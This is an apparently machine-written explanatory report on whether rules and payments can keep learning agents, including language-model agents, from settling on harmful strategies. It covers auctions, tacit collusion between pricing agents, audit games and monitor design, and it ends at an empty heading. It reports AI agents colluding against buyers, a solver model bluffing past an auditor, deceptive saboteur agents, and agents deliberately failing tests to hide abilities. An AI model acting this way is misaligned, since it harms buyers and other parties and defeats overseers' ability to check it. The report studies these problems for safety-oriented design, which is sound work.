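# Can mechanism design alone keep learning agents from settling on harmful strategies?

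## What mechanism design promises, and what changes when participants learn

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of an interaction. Game theory usually starts from given rules and predicts what self-interested participants will do under them. A mechanism designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that will lead such participants to bring it about. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, therefore calls the field game theory run in reverse. Leonid Hurwicz began it in 1960 and shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. Auctions are its best-known application, but economists also apply it to voting rules, the regulation of monopolies and the funding of public goods such as drainage.

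The classical theory was designed for people or firms and assumes that they work out their best strategies. Many participants are now programs that learn, such as bidding software in online advertising, pricing algorithms, and agents built on large language models. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that good rules do not suffice for agents built on large language models, at least where the rules cannot distinguish every circumstance that matters. Whether that claim is right depends a good deal on what the classical results promised.

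### Honest bidding and the revelation principle

In Hurwicz's formulation, a mechanism is a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns those messages into an outcome, including who pays what. The designer needs the messages because participants have private information, which is information the designer lacks. The standard example is how much an item is worth to a bidder. A designer who simply asks for this information can expect participants to give the answers that benefit them.

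The second-price auction avoids this problem. Suppose a seller offers one item to three bidders, A, B and C, who value it at 10, 7 and 5. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, A wins, pays 7 and keeps a surplus of 3. A would gain nothing by bidding 12, since the price would still be 7, and would lose the item by bidding 6. B could win only by bidding above 10 and paying 10 for something worth 7, and C would lose even more by doing the same. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a similar set of cases and explains that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but never what the bidder pays, so the best bid is the one that wins exactly when the price is below the bidder's value.

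Honest bidding is therefore best whatever the other bidders do, which makes it a dominant strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition. It requires only that each participant's strategy be best against the strategies the others are actually using, so that no participant gains by changing its own strategy alone. A mechanism is incentive compatible if following the designer's intended behaviour is each participant's best choice. Hurwicz defined this with dominant strategies. Later economists also used a weaker version, in which honesty is best on average, given what each participant believes about the others' private information. This version is easier to achieve but more fragile, since (as Ghoroghi notes) a mechanism that is incentive compatible under one set of beliefs may not be under another.

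The revelation principle explains why economists give honest reporting so much attention. It holds that a mechanism with honest reporting can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any other mechanism. For example, in a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If there are two bidders, each with a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each bids half its value in equilibrium. In a second mechanism, each bidder could instead report its value, and the mechanism would enter half that number as its bid in the original auction. Lying would only give a bidder a different bid that it could already have made in the original auction and would not have gained from, so honest reporting is an equilibrium and produces the same outcome.

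The designer can then consider only mechanisms in which participants do best by reporting truthfully. If none of these achieves the goal, no other mechanism can. Even in the classical theory, some goals are unachievable. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to the Nobel prize, describes a case in which a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation and either can refuse to trade. No mechanism can then guarantee every trade worth making.

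### What the guarantee leaves out

The theory guarantees that no single participant gains by deviating from the equilibrium the designer intends, but not that participants will be at that equilibrium. Suppose that in the second-price auction A bids 10 and the other two bid zero. A gets the item for nothing. B could win only by outbidding A, and would then pay 10 for an item worth 7 to B. B therefore has no reason to change its bid, and neither does C. These bids are also a Nash equilibrium, and the seller earns 0 instead of 7.

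An honest bid is never worse for B than a zero bid and would be better if A ever bid low, so a person who thinks it through could fairly reject the zero bid. But a program that learns from results can discover this advantage only if A sometimes does bid low. Other mechanisms have bad equilibria that can't be dismissed so easily. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes auctions of divisible goods in which bidders split the supply at a very low price, each bidding aggressively for its expected share and so deterring the others from trying to get more. It cites the British electricity market as an example. In work known as implementation theory, Maskin studied when a designer can make every equilibrium a good one and found that only some goals allow it.

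Incentive compatibility also does not prevent collusion, because it concerns only one participant deviating alone. If B agrees to stay out of the auction, A pays C's bid of 5 instead of 7 and can give B one unit of the saving. A and B each gain 1, and the seller loses 2. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) analyses this kind of side deal among agents that learn from past auctions, and finds that simple payments between the bidders can drive the seller's revenue to zero.

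The designer also cannot observe or verify some facts. For example, a buyer of software can pay for delivery but may be unable to check how much effort went into it. The revelation principle extends to such hidden actions, but it helps the designer find the best outcome that incentives allow, which can be worse than the best outcome overall. Economists study a harder version of the problem, called incomplete contracts, in which the rules cannot even distinguish the relevant circumstances.

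### Three kinds of learner

A learning agent changes its strategy in response to experience, either through training or by reasoning over its history. When the participants are learning agents, the outcome depends on how they learn.

The simplest kind, a Q-learning agent, works by trial and error. It keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another. It then moves the estimate for that action part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the situation it has reached. Ignoring future value, if an action with an estimate of 400 earns 450 and the agent closes a tenth of the gap, the new estimate is 405. The "situation" can include a rival's last move, so the agent can learn to respond differently to different moves. With enough exploration, Q-learning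 finds the best strategy in a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán stresses that other agents count as a fixed environment only while their strategies don't change, so this reasoning fails when everyone is learning at once.

No-regret learners come with a stronger guarantee. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by playing the single best fixed action throughout, holding the others' moves as they were. Over T rounds, with u(a, b) for the agent's payoff when it plays a and the others play b, it is

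max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ), summing from t = 1 to T.

A no-regret learner drives its average regret to zero. The usual example, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight on every action, raises the weights of actions that did well or would have done well, and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. If all agents learn this way, their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, patterns in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. That set is wider than the set of Nash equilibria. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two rock-paper-scissors players who always match each other and use each throw a third of the time. Neither has any regret, because no fixed throw would have done better, yet a player who noticed the pattern could win every round.

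A language-model agent usually reads a record of past rounds and reasons about what to do next, without updating any numbers between rounds. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two such agents ran competing firms for 50 rounds. Each saw prices, quantities, market shares and profits from the previous 15 rounds, along with a "Plans and Insights" document that it rewrote every round for its own later use. There is no theorem about where this sort of play ends up. The agents also start with whatever their training text contained about competition, and Lin and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much weight the agents give to future profit.

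Learning can greatly change the outcome of a second-price auction. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) let two multiplicative-weights agents bid against each other millions of times, one with a value of 1 and the other with 0.5. Honest bidding would have given a price of 0.5, but the average price was about 0.27. The high-value agent soon learned to bid above 0.5 and won practically every time. From then on, every bid open to the low-value agent earned zero, so nothing pushed its bids up to its true value, and they stayed spread out between 0 and 0.5. Neither agent had any regret to reduce. This gave the human owners a reason to misreport their values to their own agents. An owner with a value of 0.4 who reports it honestly always loses to a rival at 0.5, but by reporting 1 would win at an average price of about 0.27.

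*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem extends to truthful auctions without randomness in general, provided the high-value bidder learns at least as fast as the other. It also shows that a change to the auction's rules can fix this. If the auction occasionally gives the item to a lower bidder at random, that bidder gets enough feedback to learn to bid honestly. The result depends on how the bidders learn. In experiments the paper reviews, Q-learning agents learned to bid honestly in second-price auctions but colluded in first-price ones.

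### Two firms, and two ways to go wrong

The stakes are easier to measure in a market with two sellers. Each firm chooses how much to produce, the price is 100 minus the total quantity, and every unit costs 40 to make. Economists call this Cournot competition. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the first earns (60 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, which is largest when q₁ is half of 60 − q₂. Likewise, the second earns the most when q₂ is half of 60 − q₁. Both conditions hold only when each firm produces 20 units, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

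The firms would earn more by producing less. Their combined profit is highest at a total of 30 units, or 15 each. The table also includes the case where one firm produces 15 and the other takes advantage of it. Consumer surplus is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid, which here is half of (100 − price) × total quantity.

| | Quantities | Price | Profits | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
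| Nash equilibrium | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 and 400 | 800 |
| Joint-profit maximum | 15 and 15 | 70 | 450 and 450 | 450 |
| One firm deviates | 22.5 and 15 | 62.5 | 506.25 and 337.5 | about 703 |

Moving from the equilibrium to the joint maximum raises the firms' combined profit by 100 and costs buyers 350. Social welfare, the sum of payoffs over everyone counted, therefore rises from 800 to 900 if one counts only the firms, and falls from 1,600 to 1,350 if one counts the buyers too. (Lin and colleagues use similar numbers, with the same 100 and unit costs of 40 or 50, but two goods and a price that falls half as fast, so their figures do not carry over directly.)

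The firms are tacitly colluding if they reach 15 units each without any agreement or message. This should not hold in a single round, since either firm can gain 56.25 by producing 22.5 units, but the prospect of retaliation can sustain it when the firms meet repeatedly. Each firm also accumulates 56.25 of regret per round while both stay at 15, so two no-regret learners could not stay there forever. A Q-learner that remembers its rival's last move does not have this constraint. Regret is calculated with the rival's past quantities held fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that the rival would have responded to a larger output by raising its own.

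Huang and colleagues describe a free-riding problem between two firms whose AI agents build software together. Each agent can contribute, or leave the work to the other and share the benefit. With the textbook prisoner's dilemma payoffs, each agent gets 3 if both work and 1 if both shirk, while a lone shirker gets 5 and the other gets 0. Shirking is the dominant strategy, so both agents end up with 1. This bad outcome is the equilibrium, and self-interested agents that learn well will reach it. In the market, by contrast, the single-round equilibrium is better for buyers, and the harm begins when the agents learn to depart from it.

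This report calls both cases strategic convergence, meaning that learning agents settle on a joint pattern of play that serves them and defeats the system's goal. The term is not standard, and "serves them" applies only loosely to the shirkers, each of which is doing the best it can against the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) separates the two cases, classing free-riding as conflict, which includes any outcome that could be improved for one agent without hurting another, and reserving collusion for unwanted cooperation, with markets as the standard case. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews work by Idowu and colleagues, who list how to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation as an open problem.

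### What "alone" means

The rules alone can make working the dominant strategy if the designer knows who shirked and can fine each shirker 3. If the designer can observe only that somebody shirked, it can fine both agents 3, but then it is an equilibrium for both to work and also for both to shirk. When the other agent works, working yields 3 and shirking yields 2; when the other shirks, working yields −3 and shirking yields −2. Agents that begin by shirking may therefore never switch to working.

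The same difficulty arises in the market. If the unit cost were 55 instead of 40, two firms competing honestly would each produce 15 units, and the price would be 70. A regulator who can observe prices and quantities but not costs cannot tell those firms from a colluding pair.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their negative result does not hold if the rules can cover every relevant circumstance, which they consider unrealistic, or if the designer can make unlimited payments conditional on the right outcome. Two people can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether mechanism design is enough, because one assumes the designer has both powers and the other assumes the designer has neither.

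"Alone" here means that the designer may change the rules and payments but not the agents' goals or learning methods. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* draws a similar boundary between redesigning an interaction and redesigning the objectives of the agents in it. Rules that change while the agents run are a borderline case, and whether they count as mechanism design alone depends on whether the designer fixed the schedule of changes in advance or keeps intervening. Whether the agents settle on the outcome the designer wanted or on another that suits them better can't be determined without specifying which rules and payments the designer may use, what the designer can observe, and how the agents learn.

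## The case that well-designed incentives are enough

People who think incentives are enough often start from human institutions. Hazan (2026) argues in *Alignment as Equilibrium Design* that a legal system doesn't need judges of flawless character, because high salaries, professional reputation and legal accountability make bribes not worth taking. Hazan proposes treating AI agents the same way, with penalties, audits and corrections that make good behaviour the stable equilibrium.

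*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a practical reason to design rules that work even on entirely selfish agents. Developers can prompt or fine-tune agents to care about others, but this helps only where developers and users choose to do it, and training for stronger reasoning seems to have made language models less cooperative.

### Making misconduct cost more than it gains

The simplest such rule is a fine. In the prisoner's dilemma between the two software agents, an agent whose partner works gets 5 by shirking instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the designer catches a shirker with probability p and fines it F, the average fine for shirking is pF, so the agent does better by working when pF is more than 2. The fine must exceed 2 if shirkers are always caught, 4 if they are caught half the time and 20 if they are caught one time in ten.

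The same reasoning applies to any game with finitely many actions. The designer picks the outcome with the highest total payoff for everyone whose interests should count, works out the most that any one participant could gain by deviating alone, and sets an expected fine for deviating that is larger than that gain. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium.

In the software example, the fine also makes working strictly better whatever the partner does. An agent whose partner shirks gains only 1 by shirking too, so a fine that deters shirking when the partner works also deters it when the partner shirks. This helps a lot with learning agents, because if shirking always earns less on average, the gap in total earnings grows with every round, and the weight that a multiplicative-weights agent puts on shirking shrinks towards zero. Honest bidding in a second-price auction is only weakly dominant,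 since other bids often do equally well. This is why the low-value bidder in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations never learned to bid honestly.

Fines do need accurate detection. Suppose inspectors catch half of all shirkers but also wrongly fine a quarter of honest workers. Shirking then raises an agent's expected fine by only F/4, so F must exceed 8 to deter it. At that level, mistaken fines cost an honest worker more than 2 on average, leaving it with less than the 1 it would get if everyone shirked and there were no fines. The designer can fix this by refunding the fines, provided an agent's share of the refund doesn't depend on its own behaviour.

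Someone also has to detect the harmful behavior. The economist Gary Becker based a theory of crime on this kind of calculation in 1968, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a pair of language models. A "solver" answers questions and may bluff. An "auditor" can send an answer for a more thorough check, but each check lowers the auditor's reward. If the solver gains 2 by bluffing and loses F when caught, auditing with probability above 2/F deters it. But once the solver stops bluffing, the auditor gains nothing from checking, so it stops, and the solver can profit from bluffing again.

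The only equilibrium is therefore one in which both choose at random. The auditor audits with probability 2/F, and the solver is honest with probability

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

The fine, F, doesn't appear in this expression. Raising it from 4 to 20 cuts auditing from half of answers to a tenth but doesn't change how often the solver is honest. Paying the auditor more for each catch does raise honesty. If an audit and a false alarm each cost 1, a reward of 5 gives an honesty rate of 67% and a reward of 19 gives 90%.

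Agarwal and colleagues note that learning agents will not generally settle at this equilibrium. They use a controller that keeps trying different reward settings and favours those with the best results. In a coding pipeline built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the controller cut confident wrong answers by 52% relative to the best alternative they tried. On a separate coding benchmark, it cut them by 32% relative to training with fixed rewards.

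One reader of Hazan's post objected that the scheme assumes a process that gets the answer right whenever someone invokes it. Where no such process exists, the reader argued, developers need models that behave well even when nobody can check, so the models' character matters again. This seems right to me as far as it goes. Coding is a favourable case for the scheme because one can test code by running it.

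### When participants act together

A fine sized to the gains of a lone deviator may not stop two agents that deviate together. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to collective decisions of any kind, has this weakness. Participants report what each option is worth to them, and the mechanism picks the option with the highest reported total. Each participant then pays

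(the most the others could have had without it) − (what the others get from the chosen option).

A participant's own report cannot change the first term, so their payoff is their true value for the chosen option, plus the others' reported values, minus a constant. If the participant reports honestly, the mechanism chooses the option that maximises this payoff, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

Suppose A and B would each gain 4 from a new road and C would lose 10. If all three report honestly, the road is rejected, 8 to 10. If A alone claims a gain of 11, the road is approved, 15 to 10, but A has changed the outcome and must pay 6, the combined net loss to B and C, for a road worth only 4 to A. If A and B both claim 11, the road is approved, 22 to 10, and would still be approved if either one's report were removed. Neither pays anything, each gains 4, and C loses 10. C could block the road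 only by claiming a loss of more than 22, and would then have to pay 22. These reports are also a Nash equilibrium, so A and B need no contract to hold each other to the plan.

Economists have a partial answer to this problem. Martimort and Laffont (1997) observe in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* that the revelation principle, when applied to groups, assumes that side agreements are unenforceable or that the designer can prevent them for free. They instead let agents communicate and make side agreements, but assume that each agent still has private information.

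The colluders then face a mechanism design problem of their own. Suppose two firms bidding for a contract want the one with lower costs to win at a high price and compensate the other. Only each firm knows its own costs, and the prospect of compensation gives it a reason to lie about them. This private information can prevent some profitable side deals within a cartel, just as it prevents some worthwhile trades between a buyer and a seller. A designer can therefore choose payments so that the colluders can't agree on the harmful deals.

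Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, prove that in a large class of cases a designer can achieve as much when agents collude as when they don't, and needs to know little about how the colluders bargain. For example, if the designer's return is the same whatever the group reports, no joint lie can reduce it, and the group bears the loss from any bad decision.

These results depend on several assumptions. Che and Kim's agents are risk neutral, so they care only about average payoffs. If only some agents collude, the designer must also be able to protect the others' incentives. Results of this kind often assume that colluders coordinate their reports but not their decisions about whether to take part. The distribution of private information can also matter. Laffont and Martimort (2000) find in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* that when the users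 of a public good have positively correlated information, guarding against collusion requires giving up some efficiency.

For AI agents, the assumption of private information looks the weakest. Two copies of one model with the same inputs have little private information, so they may not face the bargaining problem that hinders human cartels. The results also concern side agreements about a single set of reports, so they don't directly cover two pricing programs that learn over thousands of rounds to keep prices high.

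### Cooperation without an outside enforcer

Fines require an authority that can collect them. CoopEval tests more modest tools, which leave every original action available and add no payoffs from outside. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. Four kinds of mechanism can make cooperation worthwhile:

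- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, so they expect five rounds. Cooperating throughout earns 10 on average. Defecting at once, against a partner who then defects forever, earns 3 + 4 = 7.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see the new partner's record. A richer version also shows the records of that partner's past partners.
- **Mediation.** Players may let a mediator choose for them. It could announce that it will cooperate if both delegate and defect on behalf of a lone delegator. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by acting alone.
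- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments between themselves. If a defector must pay a cooperating partner 2, defecting on a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers these mechanisms. If every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, mediation and contracts can each sustain that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. Repetition and the richer form of reputation can too, if the game is likely enough to continue. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that players would find it worthwhile to carry out their threats if someone deviated. In the proof, everyone plays the preferred outcome and threatens to revert to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates.

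The experiments used six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every combination three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name prices and each does best by slightly undercutting the other. For mediation and contracts, the models proposed their own designs and voted on them.

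In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps, as if users kept switching to them.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, richer record | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.321 | not calculated |
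| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

This is good evidence that rules can change what selfish language models do. Without a mechanism, nearly all the models defected almost every time, and only the oldest, GPT-4o, often cooperated. When a mechanism was in place, the models mostly justified their decisions by self-interest.

The theorem doesn't explain the differences between mechanisms, though, since it covers both contracts and the richer form of reputation. Reputation even worked better when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. The selection column doesn't involve learning, because the models' behaviour stayed fixed and only their shares of the population changed. It suggests that, under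 these rules, users who pick agents by results would pick cooperative ones, but not that agents trained for profit would stay cooperative.

The theorem also covers only the players' payoffs. Two Cournot firms both prefer producing 15 units each to the equilibrium of 20 each, so repetition or a contract can sustain the lower output, which raises prices for buyers. Tewolde and colleagues warn that such cooperation can harm outsiders.

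### One good equilibrium or only good ones

Tewolde and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. Under all their mechanisms, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and refuse any contract. Once the contract above is in force, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. But a contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it, so a player who expects the other to refuse loses nothing by refusing too.

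A designer can therefore aim for at least one good equilibrium or for every equilibrium to be good. The second aim is called full implementation, and Maskin found a condition that any goal must meet for it to be possible with Nash equilibrium. Suppose the designer wants outcome x, and the mechanism has an equilibrium that produces it. Then suppose preferences change, but x doesn't fall in anyone's ranking relative to any alternative. Nobody has gained a reason to deviate, so x is still an equilibrium outcome. If the designer no longer wants x, the mechanism has an unwanted equilibrium.

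The biblical judgment of Solomon fails this test. Anna and Beth both claim a child, and Solomon wants to give it to the real mother. The mother would rather let the other woman have the child than see it die, while the impostor would rather see it die. If Beth were the mother instead of Anna, "Anna gets the child" would still be Anna's favourite outcome, and Beth would rank it higher than she did as the impostor. Any mechanism with an equilibrium that gives Anna the child when she is the mother therefore also has one that gives her the child when Beth is.

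Mechanisms with several stages can get around this. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) shows that if participants can reason ahead, such mechanisms can fully implement almost any goal in typical economic settings, with at most three stages. Suppose that keeping the child is worth 10 to the mother and 4 to the impostor. Anna first either gives up her claim or maintains it. If she maintains it, Beth either concedes or pays 7 to take the child, in which case Anna also pays a fine of 1. If Anna is the mother, she keeps the child, because Beth won't pay 7 for something worth 4 to her. If Beth is the mother, she will pay, so Anna, foreseeing the fine, gives up her claim at the start.

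A trial-and-error learner avoids a fine only after incurring it a few times. If one agent always gives up its claim, the other never gets to practise its response. *Robust Implementation* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) studies a requirement that suits learners better. The desired outcome must be all that remains after repeatedly removing every message that is strictly worse than some alternative. The sufficient conditions include a limit on how strongly participants' preferences depend on one another's private information. Multiplicative-weights agents would first stop sending the worst messages, then those that had made sense only in response to them, and so on. Where a designer can meet this requirement, there is little reason to worry that learners will settle on a bad equilibrium.

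### A market with saboteurs

All of this assumes that agents pursue their own payoffs, but some may simply want to do damage. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market of 18 agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods. Producing a unit lowered its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. The agents had to barter, and one could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds the researchers added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of 34 participants.

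Ng and Shen compared eight sets of rules by the total utility that the average honest agent accumulated. With communication alone, the total was 1,209. Mediation did best, at 1,556. The mediator was free to use and guaranteed the exchange whenever both sides handed it a trade. An outside monitor with escalating fines, adapted from work on governance graphs, reached 1,288. A system in which agents could pay to punish others came last, at 685, because agents left the punishing to somebody else.

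A mechanism that works in theory can apparently fail because it is too much trouble to use. Contracts, the most successful mechanism in CoopEval, came in at 1,130, below communication alone. Each contract took several steps to agree on, and agents rejected some and let others expire. Agents also breached 21% of the contracts that came due, even though the penalty was twice the value of a traded unit. The cheating programs may account for some of these breaches. Only 2,717 trades took place, compared with 12,563 under communication alone.

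The researchers then replaced the simple cheats with saboteurs running on the same language model, and wrote six successive versions of the saboteurs' instructions to find the most harmful one. The strongest used deception and wasteful offers. It cut honest agents' utility under mediation by 13.3%, to 1,350, but the market did not collapse, and honest agents still came out ahead on average in every round.

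The exact figures deserve little weight, since each condition ran only once. The first set of saboteurs raised honest agents' utility by 14%, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra trading, but it could also be chance. The market's survival is easier to believe, because a mediated trade benefits both sides however many saboteurs there are. But Ng and Shen tried the strongest attack only under mediation, and the market with communication alone had also survived the simple cheats, so it is hard to say how much of the resilience came from the mechanism.

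### When the designer doesn't know what agents want

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study an even harder problem, in which the designer knows neither what the agents want nor what they can do. An agent can hide an ability by, say, failing a test on purpose, but it can't fake one it lacks. They prove that a version of the revelation principle still holds with several such agents, so the designer need only consider mechanisms in which agents report honestly and then follow recommendations.

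Their broadest result uses agents to check each other. If agents of different types always have different beliefs about the other agents, the designer can turn any behaviour that the agents are capable of into an equilibrium. One part of the reward scores each report by how well the beliefs that go with it predict the other agents' reports. Another part cancels whatever the agent would privately gain from the recommended action, and any other action brings an unlimited penalty. If the designer makes the scores large enough, an agent can never gain by lying.

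This needs the unlimited payments that Huang and colleagues exclude as unrealistic. Bergemann and colleagues reply, in effect, that raising an AI agent's rewards need not cost any money. That is plausible for a developer training its own agents, but much less plausible in a market where agents work for different firms and the payments are real.

One of their examples has two agents and two equally likely states, which one can think of as a software update being safe or unsafe. If it is safe, both agents see a clean test result. If it is unsafe, one of them, chosen at random, sees a fault. Both agents want to release the update regardless, and the human wants to release it only if it is safe. Up to a common scale, the scores are:

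| | Other reports clean | Other reports fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports clean | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports fault | 1 | −1 |

An agent that sees a clean result believes with probability 2/3 that the other agent saw one too. If the other agent is honest, the first agent's expected reward is 5/9 for reporting clean and 1/3 for reporting a fault. An agent that sees a fault knows that the other saw a clean result, so if the other is honest, it gets 1 for reporting the fault and 7/9 for reporting clean. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which the human always gets the right decision.

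But the same scores also allow a worse equilibrium. Suppose the first agent always reports clean and the second always reports a fault, whatever they see. The first gets 1/9 and would get −1 by switching, while the second gets 1 and would get 7/9. Neither gains by switching, and the update never goes out, even when it is safe. Bergemann and colleagues require only that the desired outcome be one of the equilibria, and leave full implementation, which might also deter collusion, to future work.

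Another of their results does give a unique equilibrium. Two agents each choose a number. The human wants both numbers to equal the true state θ, but each agent prefers θ plus a bias of its own. The designer doesn't know the biases but knows a curve that relates them, along which they pull in opposite directions. Rewards that depend on the gap between the two choices can then bring both as close to θ as the designer likes, because the gap reveals the biases and the rewards correct for them.

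For example, suppose the second agent's bias is always −3 times the first's. One suitable pair of rewards is −2D² for the first agent and −7D² for the second, where D is the gap. When the biases are 1 and −3, the agents miss θ by 1 and 3 without these rewards, a total squared error of 10. With them, the agents' only equilibrium is at θ + 0.2 and θ − 0.2, and the error falls to 0.08.

Even a unique equilibrium protects only against agents that deviate alone. If both agents chose θ − 1 instead, the second agent's payoff would rise by 4.96 and the first's would fall by 3.04. If the second agent could pay 4 to the first, both would be better off, and the human's error would rise from 0.08 to 2. The method also depends on knowing the curve. According to Bergemann and colleagues, the best way to link rewards is an open problem when the biases can take any combination of values.

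They also consider the auditor's own incentives. In their model, the auditor is a weak monitor that can see how biased a stronger agent is but can't tell what the right action is, and it chooses the stronger agent's reward from a menu. A biased monitor would like to misstate what it sees, so that the stronger agent's actions are closer to the ones it prefers. The designer can prevent this by adding two extreme actions to the menu. The stronger agent is tempted by these only if the monitor has misstated the bias, and they harm the monitor more than it could gain by misstating it. The monitor then does best only by reporting honestly, as long as its own bias stays within a known limit.

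Bergemann and colleagues describe their framework as static, and it assumes agents that already respond optimally to the rewards and to each other. They accept that present AI agents may lack such sophisticated beliefs about one another, and offer the model as a benchmark for more capable agents. Agents that are still learning must first reach the equilibrium, and the designer may have to pay them while they learn.

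## The case that payments can guide agents while they learn

Some researchers design mechanisms for learning agents from the start. They assume only that agents gradually shift towards strategies that have been earning more, and they look for payments that steer this shift in the right direction.

### Tolls that make adaptation reduce congestion

Sandholm (2002) worked this out for road traffic in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*. The planner doesn't know how many people want to drive or how much a trip is worth to them. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism could elicit those values, but drivers would then have to follow assigned routes, and the planner couldn't check that they did because it can only count the cars on each street. Tolls can't make the right route a dominant strategy, because a route that was best for one driver whatever the others did would be best for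 every similar driver, and they would all take it.

Suppose a thousand commuters choose between two roads. The narrow road takes 10 minutes plus 4 for every hundred cars on it, and the wide one takes 30 minutes plus 1 for every hundred cars. Without tolls, 600 drivers end up on the narrow road and 400 on the wide one, and both roads take 34 minutes. One more car on the narrow road would then delay 600 others by 0.04 minutes each, or 24 minutes in total. On the wide road, it would delay the others by only 4 minutes in total.

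Sandholm's basic scheme charges each driver for this harm. If c(u) is the travel time with u cars on the road, and c′(u) is the time that one more car adds to each trip, the toll is u × c′(u). Tolls in the table are in minutes' worth of money.

| Cars on narrow and wide road | Narrow: time + toll | Wide: time + toll | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | 34 + 24 = 58 | 34 + 4 = 38 | 34 |
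| 500 and 500 | 30 + 20 = 50 | 35 + 5 = 40 | 32.5 |
| 400 and 600 | 26 + 16 = 42 | 36 + 6 = 42 | 32 |
| 300 and 700 | 22 + 12 = 34 | 37 + 7 = 44 | 32.5 |

Drivers leave the narrow road until 400 remain, and that split also gives the lowest average travel time. If too many leave, the narrow road becomes the better choice and some come back.

This works because the tolls make each driver's gain from switching equal to the reduction in total travel time. In the first row, a driver who moves to the wide road gains the equivalent of 20 minutes, and total travel time falls by 20 minutes. Any switch that benefits the driver therefore also benefits drivers as a whole. Economists call this a potential game, because one function (here, the negative of total travel time) rises whenever somebody makes a profitable change.

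Sandholm proves that traffic then reaches the efficient pattern from any starting point. The proof covers any smooth adjustment process in which better routes tend to gain users and people keep switching until they reach an equilibrium. It also requires that travel times not level off too sharply as traffic grows (formally, u × c″(u) must exceed −2c′(u)). The planner needs to know how traffic affects travel time on each street, but not the demand for trips or the efficient pattern.

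The tolls do leave drivers worse off if they get none of the revenue back, since a trip now costs the equivalent of 42 minutes instead of 34. But if the number of drivers is fixed, only the difference between the tolls affects their choices, and Sandholm shows that the planner can adjust the scheme to raise no revenue. Here the planner would charge 6 on the narrow road and pay drivers 4 to use the wide one, so every trip would cost 32.

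The planner can freeze the tolls once traffic has settled. *Dynamic system optimal traffic assignment with atomic users* (2021) compares frozen tolls with continuously adjusted ones for a finite number of drivers. It finds that both lead to the efficient pattern in the networks it covers, though total travel time falls more smoothly when the tolls keep adjusting.

A toll that responds to use can also lose its effect as use drops. In a three-route example in *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025), half the drivers take a shortcut that slows everyone down, and the average trip cost is 8.5. A toll that builds up while people use the shortcut and fades when they stop can bring the average close to 8. It can't keep the shortcut empty, because the toll would then fade to nothing and drivers would return.

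Sandholm's result also depends on delay being equally bad for everyone. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) considers drivers who are affected differently by delay and whom the planner observes only in aggregate. In this setting, no feasible pricing produces a potential game, so the planner has to revise its estimates of the harm as it goes along.

### Rules with convergence built in

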